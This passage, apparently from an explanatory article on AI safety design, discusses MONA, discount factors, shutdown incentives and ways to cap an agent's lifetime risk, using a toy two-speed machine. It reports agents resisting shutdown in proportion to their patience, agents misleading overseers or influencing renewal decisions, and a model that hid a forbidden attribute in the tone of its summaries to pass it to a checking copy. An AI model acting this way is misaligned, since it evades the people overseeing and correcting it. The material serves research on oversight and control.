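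The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The trained model soon learned to pass the nationality to that copy through the tone of its writing.

### Why short-sighted reward can miss slow harm

Under MONA, a slow harm affects the agent's reward only if the overseer foresees it. With a discount factor of zero and no approval term, the agent would always run the two-speed machine Fast, since it gains 0.5 at once and ignores any later loss. An overseer who expects another 10,000 Slow steps values the working machine at 5,000 and would subtract 50 for a 1% risk of breaking it, so the agent would run Slow. But if the overseer believes the risk is one in 100,000, the penalty is only 0.05, and the agent runs Fast until the machine breaks.

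An agent trained on real outcomes over a long enough period could learn from such breakdowns. MONA is designed to prevent this kind of learning. Overseers could revise their judgements after an accident, but this would let the results of earlier actions influence later rewards. No experiment has shown how much of this influence is safe.

MONA also performs worse when the overseer fails to recognize a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

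With MONA, someone must still choose a period by deciding how much work counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately, which may be a small part of a project that takes 27 hours or more. The risks that the overseer accepts at each step will also still add up.

### Patience and the price of avoiding shutdown

A more patient agent protects its future reward better, including from people who want to switch it off. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under conditions that seem harmless, agents with a shutdown button will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice.

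The two-speed machine gives a simple example. Suppose an agent that always runs Slow can pay some reward now to avoid a shutdown. The most it would pay is the discounted value of the reward it would otherwise lose:

| Discount factor | Shutdown at the next step | Shutdown in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 18.3 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 452 |

The patience that makes an agent protect the machine without a safety limit therefore also makes it resist being switched off.

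One possible solution is to make agents impatient. This nearly removes the incentive to prevent a distant shutdown. But the table shows that even an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would give up nine steps of Slow reward to prevent an immediate shutdown. An impatient agent is also less useful for long projects.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, so it would gain nothing by avoiding a shutdown at the next one. But it does have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current step, for example by misleading the overseer.

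Thornley's own proposal is to keep the agent patient but give it preferences only between runs of the same length, and none between runs of different lengths. The agent then has no reason to give anything up for a longer run, but it can still work towards distant goals within a run of any given length. The difficulty is training an agent that reliably has these preferences.

An undiscounted safety limit can also affect how an agent treats shutdown. If the limit counts only harm that the agent causes by operating, shutdown adds nothing to the total. But if it also counts accidents that the agent could have prevented by staying on, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, and discounting its reward will not remove that reason. At the machine's weight of 26.9 per catastrophe, an agent certain that staying on would prevent a catastrophe would give up as much as 26.9 units of current reward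 to do so, however distant the catastrophe. This applies Thornley's reasoning to a mixed objective, and it favours counting only harm that the agent causes, although the agent then has less reason to prevent other accidents.

### Comparing the design options

The designer can give reward and safety the same discount factor, make the agent keep track of a lifetime allowance, let people renew the agent's permission to operate after each fixed term, or ban certain actions at every step. The table applies each option to the original two-speed machine over 1,000 steps. The discounted reward uses a factor of 0.9, and total output counts every step equally.

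| Design | Discounted reward | Broken within 1,000 steps | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared factor of 0.9, 5% cap on discounted risk, constant chance of Fast | 7.28 | 99.5% | 145 |
| Remembered 5% lifetime allowance | 6.86 | 5% | 478 |
| Terms of 100 steps, each with a new 5% allowance | 6.86 | 40% | 402 |
| Terms of 100 steps, with 5% divided among all ten | 5.23 | 5% | 489 |
| Ban on Fast | 5.00 | 0% | 500 |

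The design with the highest discounted reward produces the least over the machine's life, and the ban produces the most. An owner who plans to keep the machine for 1,000 steps should therefore not use rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 to choose a design.

Using the same discount factor for rewards and safety constraints makes the agent easier to train, but gives distant harm little weight. A factor closer to 1 gives distant harm more weight, but the agent then loses more if it is shut down. A shared factor also imposes a single time preference on everyone the agent serves. Pitis gives the example of a household robot serving a couple, who need not be equally patient. He asks whether there is an objective time preference the robot should use for both, and leaves the question open.

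The most direct way to enforce a lifetime limit is to give the agent a risk allowance and track how much it has used. This requires a good estimate of each action's risk and a record that neither the agent nor its operator can reset. For language-model agents, the operator would probably have to keep the record outside the model. The agent may use the whole allowance early, leaving none for later users.

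Fixed terms let people correct their estimate of the risk. If 100 machines each take five Fast steps during a term, about five will break if the hazard is 1% per step and about ten if it is 2%, so the owners can notice the difference before they renew. But renewal limits lifetime risk only if people add up the risk across terms. If the reward ignores what happens after a term, the agent has a reason to take risks near the end or leave harm for the next term. If the reward depends on renewal, the agent has a reason to influence the people who decide whether to renew it.

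A ban needs no discount factor, no memory and no estimate of accumulated risk. An operator can often enforce it from outside the agent, for instance by denying the agent permission to delete backups. However, the designer has to identify the dangerous actions in advance, and a series of permitted actions can still do harm together. A ban also rules out risks that would have been worth taking. It loses little reward on this machine, because Fast earns only twice as much as Slow, but if a single Fast step earned 1,000, refusing to take it would give up more reward than the machine earns in total from running Slow.

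Designers can also combine these options to offset each one's weaknesses. A ban could cover irreversible actions and any change to the record of risk, while a remembered allowance could cover the remaining risks. People would review both the ban and the allowance at the end of each term. No experiment has tested this combination on an agent that runs for a long time.
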